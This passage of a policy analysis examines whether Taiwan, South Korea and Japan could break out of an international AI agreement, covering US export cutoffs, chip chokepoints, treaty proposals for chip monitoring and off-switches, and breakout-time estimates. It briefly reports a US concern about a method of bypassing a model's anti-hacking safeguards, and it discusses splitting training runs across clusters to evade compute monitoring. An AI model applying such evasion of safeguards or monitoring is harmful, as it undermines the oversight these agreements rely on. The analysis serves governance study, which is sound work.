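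In October 2022, the American suppliers Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research were withdrawing staff from the Chinese memory maker YMTC within about a week of new US rules, according to Bloomberg's *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China's Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban*. Tom's Hardware's *Chip Toolmakers Cut Off China's YMTC* reported that the three companies and a fourth toolmaker also stopped selling YMTC new machines.

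A full US cutoff of one of the three states would probably take effect roughly like this:

| Time since the order | What would stop | What would continue |
|---|---|---|
| First day | American AI models and cloud services; updates and support for chip design software; Nvidia's technical help | Installed accelerators in local hands; installed design software; chip factories |
| First month | Visits by American service engineers; new machines and many spare parts; imports of accelerators | Factories running on local staff and spares; training on existing clusters |
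| First year | Much of the most advanced chip production; most new chip designs; many foreign orders | Clusters with enough spare accelerators; some older chip lines |

The first day would matter most in Japan, where Amazon, Microsoft and Google probably own a large share of the accelerators and could lock local users out remotely. The government could still seize the machines, but its engineers would have to rebuild the software that runs them. A cutoff would do much less harm to a cluster that a Japanese or Korean company owned and operated. If that cluster was large enough, it could finish a training run the size of Grok 4's before most of the damage in the table's last row occurred.

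### The June 2026 cutoff of Claude Fable 5

The US government has shown that it can quickly cut off its allies' access to AI models. On 12 June 2026, it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company therefore had to disable both models for every customer, though its other models stayed available. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public three days earlier, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic cuts access to AI models over US 'national security' order* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known US use of export-control powers of this kind.

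The government was worried about a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards against misuse for hacking. Anthropic replied that, in the demonstration it had seen, the model found only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ended the restrictions by letter on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Lutnick wrote on X that officials had spent the time ensuring the model's "alignment" with US interests, Fortune (2026) reported.

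Samsung, SK Telecom and South Korea's state internet security agency gained access to Mythos at the start of June and lost it within two weeks, according to *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty* (Nam, 2026). In July the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, announced that South Korea would have its own cybersecurity model by the end of the year. *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* (Park, 2026) describes similar efforts to reduce reliance on foreign AI in Japan, Britain, Canada and the European Union. According to *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* (Nam, 2026), Ha Jung-woo, a minister-level official on South Korea's presidential AI council, said in August that controls on foreign access could return at any time and that the country had to keep its own ability to make frontier models.

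Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, draw a more cautious lesson. They agree that the United States can withdraw access in days, regardless of alliances, but think that few states can train frontier models at the leaders' pace. They recommend negotiating guaranteed access, keeping open-weight models in reserve and pooling resources with neighbours. The episode is awkward for an AI agreement because, by cutting off its allies' access, Washington gave them a respectable reason to build the computing clusters and training teams that a breakout would need.

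### Defence and arms

Japan and South Korea have defence treaties with the US, signed in 1960 and 1953 respectively. About 55,000 American troops are stationed in Japan and 28,500 in South Korea, and both countries rely on American nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Either side can end either treaty with a year's notice, but a US president could weaken this protection much sooner by reducing troops, sharing less intelligence or casting doubt on the promise to defend the country. South Korea also wants American help with the nuclear-powered submarines that President Trump approved in 2025.

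The United States has no defence treaty with Taiwan. It ended the old one after recognising the government in Beijing in 1979. The Taiwan Relations Act of that year commits the United States to supply defensive weapons but not to fight for the island. Taiwan buys most of its major weapons from the United States and often waits years for delivery.

Arms supplies are therefore the easiest kind of protection for Washington to withhold. *Trump Holds Taiwan's Arms, Taxes Its Chips* (Shalev 2026), a newsletter article, reports that Trump had $11 billion of weapons for Taiwan on hold when he met China's leader, Xi Jinping, in May 2026. Trump said he would "make a determination", and the weapons were still on hold at last report. An American president who will delay arms during ordinary diplomacy with China would presumably also delay them over a breakout he considered dangerous.

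### Trade deals and tariffs

In January 2026 the United States and Taiwan agreed that Taiwanese technology companies would invest at least $250 billion in the United States. Fox Business' *US, Taiwan come to $250B 'America First' tariff deal over semiconductors* reports that another $250 billion in credit guarantees will support further expansion there. The two governments' unofficial representative offices signed the deal, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership*.

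In return, Washington limited its general tariff on Taiwanese goods to 15% and linked relief from separate chip tariffs to production in America. While a Taiwanese company is building a US chip plant, it may import up to 2.5 times the plant's planned output without paying those chip tariffs. Once the plant is finished, the limit falls to 1.5 times. A company that stopped building would gradually lose this benefit.

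The Trump administration wants much more production to move to the United States, but accounts of its target differ. Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-Taiwan Trade Agreement Leaves Major Questions Open* describes it as moving 40% of Taiwan's semiconductor supply chain there. Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) describes it as meeting 40% of American demand for advanced chips from domestic plants by the end of Trump's term, which would require far less from Taiwan. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, has called the goal unrealistic, and many Taiwanese fear that the United States would be less willing to defend the island if it no longer needed Taiwanese chips.

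Taiwan exported $198 billion of goods to the United States in 2025, 78% more than the year before. Raising the tariff on all of them by 25 percentage points would cost about $50 billion a year if trade didn't shrink, more than 25 times the price of the accelerators needed for a training run the size of Grok 4's. American buyers would pay much of it, because a large share of these exports is computer hardware they can't easily get elsewhere. The trade agreement between the two also commits Taiwan to buy $44.4 billion of American gas and oil, so the United States will supply more of the fuel for Taiwan's power stations.

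South Korea and Japan also pledged investments in 2025, of $350 billion and $550 billion respectively, to win lower tariffs. These arrangements remain unsettled because the US Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the president couldn't use emergency economic powers to impose tariffs. In November the USTR (2026), the US government's trade office, found that 14 economies were harming American commerce through excess manufacturing capacity. It proposed new tariffs that would keep the total rate for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan within 15%, according to The Korea Times' *US proposes tariffs over excess production* (2026). Korean goods already face a 12.5% tariff, so their rate would rise by at most 2.5 percentage points (The Korea Times' *US proposes excess capacity tariffs on Korean goods within agreed 15% ceiling* (2026)).

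These tariffs can't start until after a hearing on 25 January 2027, two months after the proposal. The president can change national-security tariffs on chips faster, but tariffs of any kind take months to do serious damage. They would be most useful as a threat before a breakout begins.

### Pax Silica and Taiwan's place in it

Pax Silica is a US-led declaration on securing the supply chain for AI, from minerals to finished chips. Japan and South Korea have signed it. Taiwan has not signed, but in January 2026 it issued a joint statement with the United States supporting the declaration's principles. By April the declaration had 14 signatories, including the Netherlands, according to the Stimson Center.

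CEPA, a Washington think tank, criticises the Pax Silica declaration's vague commitments and unclear membership rules. It also quotes a complaint that the United States expects its partners to coordinate their export controls while allowing Nvidia to sell H200 accelerators to China for a 25% fee. Pax Silica would not oblige Japan to act against a Korean breakout, or South Korea to act against a Japanese one. But participating officials meet regularly, and they could use those meetings to agree which machines and chemicals to withhold.

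The H200 sales also show how much control Washington has over the route a Taiwanese product takes. Taiwan makes these chips and China buys them, but they must first pass through a US testing laboratory so that the US government can collect its 25% (Tang and Tran, *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, 2026).

### What China could do

China could blockade Taiwan, which keeps little natural gas in reserve. Chinese forces have practised surrounding the island several times, most recently on a large scale in December 2025. Beijing has long treated a Taiwanese nuclear weapon as possible grounds for using force, and might come to treat a forbidden AI model the same way. Even a partial blockade would stop most of the exports that make Taiwan valuable to others. It would also cut off most of China's own supply of Taiwanese chips and risk a war with the United States, so Beijing would probably start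 with threats.

China can pressure all three states by withholding materials. Chinese companies supply nearly all the world's gallium and germanium, which chipmakers use in certain components. Recorded Chinese exports of germanium to Taiwan fell to zero between 2022 and 2024, according to the Stimson Center. In October 2025 China announced controls modelled on the American rule. They would have required licences for foreign goods containing as little as 0.1% of Chinese rare earths by value, and China would have reviewed uses in advanced chips case by case. It suspended the controls a month later under a trade truce. Hamamoto says the two governments have announced that the truce will run to 10 January 2027.

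Of the three states, Japan has the most experience with foreign governments restricting its supplies. China disrupted Japan's rare-earth supplies in 2010. In January 2026 it banned exports to Japan of goods with possible military uses, after Prime Minister Takaichi Sanae said that an attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival. Japan had built stocks and found other suppliers since 2010, but it still depends on China for some heavy rare earths. Shortages would affect magnets and machine parts first, so they would have little effect on an AI model already in training.

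South Korean companies have chip plants in China. Samsung makes a large share of its flash memory in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes a large share of its ordinary DRAM in Wuxi. China could tax, inspect or seize these plants. The United States also controls their future, because they have needed annual American licences for their equipment since the end of 2025. Losing the plants would be expensive for both companies, but it wouldn't reduce HBM production in South Korea.

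### How Taiwan could join an AI agreement

Taiwan would struggle even to join an AI agreement. It lost China's seat in the United Nations in 1971, and only about a dozen states recognise it. Beijing would probably object to Taiwan signing as a state and might claim that its own signature covered the island. Taiwan's government would reject that claim, and Chinese officials couldn't inspect TSMC's factories in any case.

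Nuclear inspections offer a better model. Taiwan lost its membership of the International Atomic Energy Agency after 1971, but the agency has continued to inspect its reactors under an arrangement that includes the United States. Taiwan could similarly declare that it would follow an AI agreement's limits and let inspectors in under a contract with the United States. The two unofficial offices that signed the January 2026 deal could sign that contract.

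If Taiwan had only made a declaration, it would be unclear how it could leave. An ordinary treaty sets a notice period and explains how members may respond to a violation, but Taiwan could withdraw a declaration overnight and argue that it had broken no treaty. Other states might deny it members' protections, such as guaranteed access to accelerators, while still expecting it to obey the limits. This would be a serious weakness in an agreement that depends on tracking chips, because Taiwan packages most of them.

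### The nuclear programmes Washington stopped

South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, started a secret nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s, after the United States decided to withdraw about 20,000 troops. A French company agreed to supply the plant the programme needed to separate plutonium from used reactor fuel. By late 1974 American officials had worked out what Park was doing. They warned Seoul that it was endangering the alliance and American financing for its civilian reactors, and pressed France and Canada to hold back equipment. South Korea ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975 and cancelled the French plant in early 1976, though some related research continued for a few years.

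Taiwan also began working on nuclear weapons after China's first nuclear test in 1964, using a research reactor from Canada. Under American pressure in 1976 and 1977, it promised not to separate plutonium and closed some facilities, but it later resumed work in secret. Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of its nuclear research institute, had been passing information to the CIA and left for the United States in January 1988. Within months, the United States made Taiwan close the reactor.

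Japan, by contrast, separates plutonium for civilian use with American consent and under international inspection. It owns about 44 tonnes, with fewer than 9 in Japan and the rest in Britain and France. The plutonium in Japan alone would be enough for about a thousand bombs at 8 kilograms each, the standard figure for inspections.

The South Korean and Taiwanese nuclear cases suggest that American pressure on an ally works well when it is early and private, and when other suppliers cooperate. They also show that a government may resume its program later. Japan's case suggests that other states will accept a large stock of sensitive nuclear material if inspectors can count it and the owner is a trusted ally. An AI agreement might treat Noetra's planned cluster the same way.

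But the nuclear programmes took years, whereas a state with enough installed accelerators might finish a forbidden model in months. Stored plutonium is also easier to check because it should sit unused, while a lawful AI cluster runs day and night, and a forbidden training run may look much like an allowed one from outside. And in the 1970s the United States could threaten South Korea and Taiwan without risking its own supply of anything important.

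### Whether Washington could punish its chip suppliers

Some Korean experts think chips give their country leverage. After the Fable 5 cutoff, Lim Jong-in of Korea University told Nam that no advanced AI model can work without semiconductors and that South Korea should use its strength in chipmaking to secure access. Lim was recommending that South Korea become a trusted partner, but the same reasoning could lead a government to think that Washington wouldn't dare punish it.

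A general cutoff of Taiwan would hurt the United States badly. At late-2025 prices, Taiwan packages about $6.6 billion of accelerators a week, and about $5 billion worth go to the United States if it still takes 78% of new computing power. China has shown that a supplier can use such dependence as leverage. The United States withdrew its 2025 restrictions on chip design software soon after China agreed to resume rare-earth exports.

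The argument is weaker for narrow penalties. Washington could blacklist the data centre and the developer, withhold weapons and refuse visas to the researchers while TSMC continued to make Nvidia's chips. Unlike China, Taiwan and South Korea also depend on the United States for defence. A state that seized American companies' accelerators would already have stopped the deliveries that made Washington cautious, so Washington would have less to lose from a harsher response.

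A breakout would be harder to punish if the state used accelerators it already owned, because its exports could continue as usual. This would favour South Korea after 2027 and Japan after mid-2028, if their planned clusters are ready on time. Washington would then have to choose between accepting the new model and starting a dispute with an important supplier. I expect it would use the narrow penalties first, but they might not persuade a government that thought its survival depended on the model.

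### How soon others would notice

Nvidia and its customers would soon notice if a state took accelerators from the production line, and foreign engineers in the chip factories might hear of it even sooner. The engineers would be less likely to notice a training run, because few of them enter the data centres where training happens.

Nvidia has developed software that can show which country a Blackwell accelerator is in. Tang and Tran report that early versions of such methods are accurate to a few hundred miles, enough to tell Taiwan from Texas but perhaps not from nearby Japanese islands or the Chinese coast. A government could refuse to run the software, but it would look suspicious if thousands of accelerators suddenly stopped reporting their locations.

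A state could make a run harder to detect by dividing it among several lawful clusters. Some experts whom Tang and Tran consulted said the monitoring threshold might have to be ten times lower if a run could be split across about ten clusters. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would then look like ten runs of 10²⁵, and inspectors would have to examine many more ordinary customers to find it. The run would be somewhat slower, but each site's electricity use might hardly change.

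The estimates below assume that the agreement provides for counting accelerators but not for watching what they calculate.

| Type of breakout | Who would probably notice first | Detection time |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan keeps accelerators meant for export | Nvidia and its customers | Same day to one week |
| South Korea or Japan moves private companies' accelerators to one site | Suppliers, displaced users or journalists | 1–6 weeks |
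| Any of the three trains secretly on existing lawful clusters | An insider or a foreign intelligence service | 1–6 months, possibly after training ends |
| Any of the three orders a new national training chip | Suppliers of design software and machines | Probably before the chips are ready |

These are guesses, since no one has tried to hide a training run from inspectors. The third is the most uncertain, because a project needs a few hundred people and any of them might talk, as Chang did in Taiwan. All three states are open societies with active newspapers and close ties to American intelligence, so six months of secrecy is unlikely, but a 90-day run needs only three months.

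## Withholding chips from others compared with building AI at home

If South Korea stopped exporting HBM, about four-fifths of the world's production of AI accelerators would stop within roughly three months, but South Korea would be hardly any closer to a frontier model. A state can slow other states' AI by controlling just one step that nobody else can take over in time, whereas building frontier AI requires every step, including supplying the electricity and the people. People discussing chip-producing states often treat the ability to slow others' AI as evidence of the ability to build frontier AI.

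### One step or every step

Two simple rules capture the difference in chip manufacturing:

harm to others = the largest share of any step located in the state

output of its own = the smallest share of any step located in the state

| State | Largest share | Smallest share |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | About 90%, advanced packaging | Under 10%, HBM from Micron's plants |
| South Korea | About 80%, HBM | Under 10%, logic dies and advanced packaging |
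| Japan | About 90%, EUV photoresists | None, logic dies at 5 nm or newer |

These shares are rough and assume that installed machines keep running. Even a few percent of world output would be plenty for one training run, so Taiwan's main gaps are outside its chip factories. Japan lacks logic dies, so it could not make any accelerators, however much photoresist it had.

Akimitsu uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squared percentage market shares of all suppliers, to measure how hard a step is to replace. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. Advanced packaging scores 8,100. HBM scores 4,174, equivalent to 2.4 equal suppliers. But Samsung and SK Hynix would both have to obey an order from the South Korean government. If they count as one supplier with 83% of the market and Micron has the other 17%, HBM scores about 7,200, equivalent to 1.4 equal suppliers.

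Akimitsu also argues that losing such an input is a much bigger threat than paying more for it, because the input is a small part of the final product's cost. In 2018 South Korea bought less than $400 million of three specialised materials from Japan, while its chip exports were worth about $127 billion. Doubling the materials' price would have done South Korea little harm, but Japan restricted their supply instead.

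### Japan's 2019 restrictions on South Korea

The materials were EUV photoresist, hydrogen fluoride for etching and cleaning wafers, and fluorinated polyimide for flexible displays. Japanese exporters had been able to ship them to South Korea under general licences lasting up to three years. From 4 July 2019 they needed a separate licence for each contract, and officials could take about 90 days to decide. In August Japan also removed South Korea from its list of trusted export destinations.

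The Japanese government said that South Korea's controls on sensitive goods were inadequate. Most outside observers saw Japan's action as retaliation for a 2018 Korean court ruling that ordered a Japanese steelmaker to compensate Koreans for forced labour during the Second World War.

No Korean chipmaker reported stopping a production line. Japan approved a first shipment of photoresist in early August, some hydrogen fluoride gas by the end of that month, and liquid hydrogen fluoride in November. Stockpiles covered much of the gap. Extra photoresist came from a Belgian plant owned by a joint venture of JSR, a Japanese company. The venture could export from Belgium without Japanese government approval.

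Korean firms then replaced Japanese hydrogen fluoride much more successfully than Japanese photoresist. Soulbrain expanded its production of very pure liquid hydrogen fluoride within months, and SK Materials began mass-producing the gas form in 2020. Japan's share of South Korea's hydrogen fluoride imports fell from about 42% in 2018 to 8% in 2022. Its share of photoresist imports fell only from 93% to 77%, although the American company DuPont agreed in January 2020 to develop and make EUV photoresist in South Korea. Photoresist was slower to replace because of the need for retesting.

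Japanese suppliers lost business that mostly did not return. South Korea's imports of Japanese hydrogen fluoride fell from $67 million in 2018 to $9 million in 2020. Stella Chemifa, a leading producer, reported that its operating profit fell by more than 80% in the quarter after the restrictions began. Korean consumers boycotted Japanese goods, and Japan's beer exports to South Korea fell almost to nothing that autumn. Seoul also nearly ended its military intelligence-sharing agreement with Japan.

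The dispute ended through diplomacy. In March 2023 the South Korean government proposed compensating the forced labourers through a Korean foundation. Japan lifted the restrictions on the three materials later that month, and South Korea withdrew its complaint at the World Trade Organization. Japan put South Korea back on the trusted list in July. The case shows that a supplier can lose customers by imposing even a mild restriction if those customers can make the material themselves.

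### Taiwan's controls and its newest process

Taiwan restricts exports mainly to keep advanced technology from particular users. In June 2025 it added 601 organisations, including Huawei and China's leading foundry, SMIC, to a list of buyers that Taiwanese exporters can supply only with a permit. Taiwan also protects chipmaking knowledge through its National Security Act, under which prosecutors charged three people in August 2025 over the alleged theft of TSMC's 2 nm secrets. One of the three was a former TSMC engineer who had joined Tokyo Electron.

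Another rule limits what TSMC can make abroad. Earlier in 2025, the government said foreign plants had to stay at least one process generation behind Taiwan. In November, officials described a stricter version, known as N-2, that requires a gap of two generations. With 2 nm production in Taiwan, N-2 allows the 5 nm generation abroad, which includes the 4 nm chips made in Arizona. Whether TSMC can also make 3 nm chips abroad depends on whether its next process, A16, counts as a new generation, since it is closely related to the 2 nm process.

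The N-2 rule protects Taiwan's position in phone chips better than its position in AI. Nvidia's B300 uses a 4 nm process, and even the newer Rubin uses 3 nm, so a foreign plant that obeys the rule can already make dies for a very good accelerator. Packaging gives Taiwan more leverage, because most of the world's capacity for it is still on the island.

Withholding chips from China may also weaken Taiwan's security. Many Taiwanese hope that China will not attack a place whose factories it needs, an idea known as the silicon shield. Lawfare suggests that this protection may be changing as American controls cut China off from Taiwan's best chips. *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, recommends that Washington use its own dependence on Taiwan to argue, including to Beijing, for keeping the island stable. That argument will be less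 persuasive to Beijing if China can't buy the chips.

### How long withholding works and what it costs

A cutoff reduces production only if stocks run out before a replacement arrives:

output lost = share withheld × (time to replace − time covered by stocks)

In 2019, stocks and approved shipments of hydrogen fluoride lasted until replacements were available, so the loss was close to zero. By contrast, if South Korea withheld 80% of the world's HBM supply, stocks lasted one month and new factories took two years, the world would lose about 18 months of normal accelerator production.

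The next table gives rough estimates for complete cutoffs. The South Korean sales figures come from Bernstein's estimates of Samsung's and SK Hynix's HBM revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The photoresist figure is a guess based on the size of the market.

| What the state withholds | When accelerator deliveries fall | Time to replace most of the supply | Value of sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
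| Taiwan: finished accelerators | Within days | 3 years or more | $6.6 billion a week, mostly American designers' revenue |
| South Korea: HBM | After about 10 weeks | 2 years or more | $1.3 billion a week |
| Japan: EUV photoresists | After 5–8 months | 1–3 years | Probably under $100 million a week |

Japan's cutoff would be by far the cheapest to start, but the slowest to take effect and the hardest to target at one country. A finished accelerator has a known buyer, but photoresist goes to TSMC or Samsung, which use it in chips for customers all over the world, including Japan. If Tokyo wanted to slow only one country's AI, it would have to persuade the foundries to refuse that country's orders and trust them to notice front companies.

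China got around American controls through stockpiling, continued servicing and front companies. Besides Sophgo, Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* names PowerAir as a firm through which Huawei obtained TSMC dies. These purchases made China's own production hard to measure. Internal US government sources put one year's output of Huawei's Ascend chips at 200,000, while others projected 700,000 or more because they included chips with TSMC dies.

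A long cutoff also gives the target a reason to build what it lacks. Hale (2026), in *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'*, reports on research reaching that conclusion. But the Chinese industry can become more self-sufficient and still fall further behind in volume, because Nvidia's output is growing so fast. Epoch AI estimates that without foreign memory, Huawei's output of AI computing power could fall to about 1% of Nvidia's by 2028, even as its chips improve.

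A buyer can prepare before any cutoff. AEI's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026), a report on American dependence on China, calls self-sufficiency unrealistic but says that reserves and second suppliers approved in advance could greatly reduce China's leverage. The same measures would reduce Japan's leverage, but they would do little to reduce South Korea's in 2026 because every HBM maker has already sold its output.

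Withholding chips also costs the exporter more than the first weeks' lost sales. ITIF, a Washington think tank, modelled a complete separation of American chipmakers from the Chinese market and warns that lower revenue could reduce their research spending and weaken the lead that gave the United States its leverage. A Korean ban on HBM exports would be even riskier, because customers would finance new factories elsewhere as soon as they doubted Seoul's reliability.

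Even a perfect cutoff leaves the target with every accelerator it already has. If world computing power grows 3.3-fold a year and one state receives no new chips, its position relative to normal growth after T months is:

computing power compared with no cutoff = 3.3^(−T/12)

That is 55% after six months, 30% after a year and 9% after two years. Withholding chips can therefore do a lot to stop a state from building its next generation of clusters.

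### Epoch AI's model of a Taiwan supply shock

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that China was 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. It modeled a shock to supply from Taiwan and a wider economic separation by tracing chips through input-output tables.

An input-output table records what each industry buys from every other. Suppose that $100 of cars contains $5 of chips bought directly and $20 of electronics, and that 30% of the electronics' value is chips. The cars then depend on $11 of chips, more than twice the direct amount. The standard calculation follows these links through the whole economy:

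x = (I − A)⁻¹ × d

Here d is the final goods people buy, A is the table of what each industry needs from the others per dollar of output, I is the identity matrix, and x is the total production required. An analyst can then reduce the supply of Taiwanese chips in this model and see which industries lose their inputs. China is plausibly highly exposed, because much of what its large electronics industry assembles contains imported chips.

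The method has well-known weaknesses. It measures inputs by their cost, so it understates the importance of a chip worth a few dollars whose absence can stop a factory from finishing a car. It usually assumes that each product needs a fixed mix of inputs, so it ignores companies' ability to use stocks or redesign a product. Most tables also put all chips in one broad electronics category, so they don't distinguish an AI accelerator from a chip for a washing machine.

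The 2.7 therefore measures the exposure of the two economies as a whole, and their exposure in AI may be the reverse. The United States gets most new AI computing power, nearly all of it from chips packaged in Taiwan, while China makes some of its own accelerators. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that a war would probably disrupt Chinese chip production less than Taiwanese production, unless the United States bombed the factories. It adds that China could still fall behind if it depended on foreign chips, because the United States would almost certainly stop selling them and crack down harder on smuggling. The United States would also keep TSMC's Arizona plant.

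A war would cost far more than a peaceful refusal to export. In a Bloomberg Economics scenario published by Insurance Journal (2026), a war between the United States and China over Taiwan costs the world $10.6 trillion in its first year, about 9.6% of global output. The lost chips are an important part of this scenario, but the figure can't be used to estimate the damage Taiwan would cause by withholding them.

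### An agreement that would monitor chip production

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed proposal for using this supply chain in an agreement. It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The draft agreement bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Owners would have to keep any group of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared, monitored facility.

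Inspectors would follow HBM and logic dies from the factories through testing, packaging and server assembly until the finished accelerators reached a declared facility. They would also track EUV scanners. Any plant they couldn't monitor would have to stop production. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because there are few suppliers and because AI chips are easy to recognise by their specialised circuits and large amounts of HBM. As a precedent, they cite a 1987 US–Soviet missile treaty that let inspectors weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles leaving former missile plants.

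Members could normally sell accelerators to each other, but they would need the agreement of an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, to sell the machines that make them. Scher and colleagues explain that an accelerator is useful for a few years, whereas a factory can produce chips for many. They are especially worried that a country could join, build up a chip industry with other members' help and then withdraw. The council could also cap annual chip production to prevent members from accumulating spare capacity.

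Taiwan would find this rule the hardest to accept. TSMC would need Beijing's approval for each new Dutch or Japanese machine covered by the rules, so China could slowly deprive TSMC's most advanced factories of equipment without breaking the agreement. Japan's toolmakers would need the same approval for their exports, and Rapidus might never get enough machines to reach volume production. The rule would strongly favour existing producers, since TSMC and Samsung would at least keep the factories they already had.

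South Korea would have to give up most of its national model programme. By the estimates given earlier, the main training runs of A.X K2 and Solar Open 2 exceeded the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, and Motif 3 was almost exactly at it. Japan's largest models also exceeded it. A cap on accelerators would also cut sales of HBM, which now earn Korean companies enormous profits.

In return, the three could reasonably ask for seats on the council. Scher and colleagues expect that it may admit states with "specific leverage over AI development", which all three have. If Beijing blocked a seat for Taiwan, Taiwan could instead ask for automatic approval of replacement machines and spare parts. All three could also ask for guaranteed access to computing power for permitted uses, compensation when the council lowered production, and promises of protection against countries that objected to their role.

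Requiring members to give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips could increase Taiwan's breakout capacity. If companies could give notice only after testing a chip, about 1.2 million H100-equivalents would be waiting in Taiwan at its 2026 rate of production. Allowing notice while the chips were still in packaging would avoid this.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaving existing chips and factories in place makes a fast breakout possible. They estimate that if members dismantled both, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild what it needed for a breakout. They chose to leave both in place to preserve the benefits of existing AI, relying on inspections and a willingness to enforce the rules.

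The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) objects to any approach that counts and caps AI like a class of weapons. It considers AI a general-purpose capability and sees the strategic contest as one over inputs such as computing power, factories and talent. It also thinks China benefits from slowing others down while trying to speed itself up. Monitoring chip production partly answers this objection because it limits computing power and factories, but talent is much harder to count. Scher and colleagues would also restrict AI research, which many governments would probably find harder to accept than factory inspections.

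### Plan A and the Secure Chips Agreement

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends a less restrictive deal called Plan A. The United States and China would delay superintelligence to 2040 from 2030, when it would otherwise arrive in the scenario. They would let AI capabilities rise slowly under a shared ceiling rather than freeze development.

*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay defending the plan, describes the rules for hardware. Chip factories, buyers and data centres would register and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell. Data centres that train AI would publish the size of their runs and prove which code they were using. Eventually the chips would carry software that lets either the US or Chinese government stop them at any time. The essay's guess is that the rules would raise chip prices by a few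 percent.

The three states would therefore have to let two foreign governments hold off-switches for their data centres. They could ask for switches of their own, or for a rule that no government could use one without evidence of a violation. They would also gain from joining, since the plan gives middle powers that join a share of computing power. The plan projects that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries will each have at least a quarter as much computing power as the leading developer. South Korea and Japan could each ask for one of those companies to be theirs.

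Plan A would make breakout easier in one respect, because companies would have to publish the research behind their models, though not the trained models themselves. A state with few experienced researchers could then copy good methods, so chips would make up more of what it still lacked. The off-switches would have to work on chips still in Taiwanese warehouses as well as on those in data centres. Otherwise Taiwan, with the most new accelerators, would have the fewest controls on them.

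*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that relies more directly on withholding chips. Belfield models the agreement on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and builds it from existing chip export controls. Countries could import advanced chips only if an international agency certified that they regulated frontier AI properly. A US-led partnership of allied governments and companies could carry out frontier training.

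Taiwan, South Korea and Japan would have to refuse sales to uncertified countries and accept certification themselves. The partnership would fail if they kept selling to those countries, so they could ask for a real role in it, including access to its models and places for their researchers. The partnership would suit Japan and South Korea better than a council run by Washington and Beijing. Taiwan might get the same benefits but would face more anger from China, particularly if China was among the countries refused.

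### Guardians of the supply or AI powers in waiting

LawAI presents the case for treating chip producers as guardians of an agreement whose members regulate frontier AI, share its benefits and prevent outsiders from undercutting them. The agreement relies on the ability of the United States and its allies to deny chips and data centres to states that don't comply, much as nuclear agreements rely on control of highly enriched uranium. On this view, Taiwanese packaging and Korean memory are useful because their producers can refuse to sell them.

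South Korea's frontier project and Japan's Noetra give some support to the view that chip-producing states could readily become AI powers. These states already make the parts that are hardest to copy, and governments can buy servers and recruit researchers faster than they can create another TSMC. But both plans depend on Nvidia's finished accelerators, which any rich country could buy if it was allowed to. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that no single Western market creates enough demand to match China's scale, and a chip designed only for South Korea or Japan would also have too little demand.

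Taiwan, South Korea and Japan can already act as guardians by withholding chips, but they would also have to withhold them from friendly countries. If an American developer broke an agreement, Taiwan would have to stop shipments to the United States, which supplies its weapons, and Beijing would doubt that Taiwan would do so. The three could make their promise more believable by asking for a rule that automatically pauses exports when inspectors confirm a violation. Washington would still object, but the three governments would not have to decide when to stop exports.

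## Estimated breakout times for each state and for the three together

South Korea could probably match the frontier of late 2026 in about 21 months, Japan in 28 and Taiwan in 30, if each used its installed chips and any others it could take. Together, they might need only 12 months. These are original calculations for the middle reference value of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and several inputs are guesses. More computing power would help South Korea most, whereas Taiwan and Japan mainly lack experienced people.

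### The inputs

As before, breakout time is the longer of getting a cluster running and preparing, plus the training time. With repeats included, the training time is:

training months = C × (1 + k) ÷ (N × 7.9 × 10²⁰)

C and N are again the required FLOP and the number of H100-equivalents, and k, the share of the run that is repeated, is 0.5. The last number is the FLOP one H100-equivalent performs in a month at 30% utilisation, which suits an inexperienced team better than the 40% used for the reference values. With 160,000 H100-equivalents, the middle run takes 5.9 months.

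The estimates of preparation time have the weakest evidence. They are 9 months for South Korea, 18 for Japan and 24 for Taiwan, if each state relies on its own models. South Korea's figure is near the low end of its estimated lag of 8 to 15 months because a large cluster would remove one cause of the lag. Taiwan would first have to create a team that could train a large model from scratch.

The geometric mean of the disclosed total and the estimate based on economic output gives about 71,000 H100-equivalents installed in Taiwan, 94,000 in South Korea and 122,000 in Japan. A government could probably use about half of them, or roughly 35,000, 45,000 and 60,000 respectively, because the others would be in small clusters, in foreign hands or too important to their users. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) points out that neither a company's headquarters nor a plant's location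 is enough to establish government control. The usable number for South Korea could still be too high, since *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) lists it among the American allies with no major publicly known concentration of AI chips in operation.

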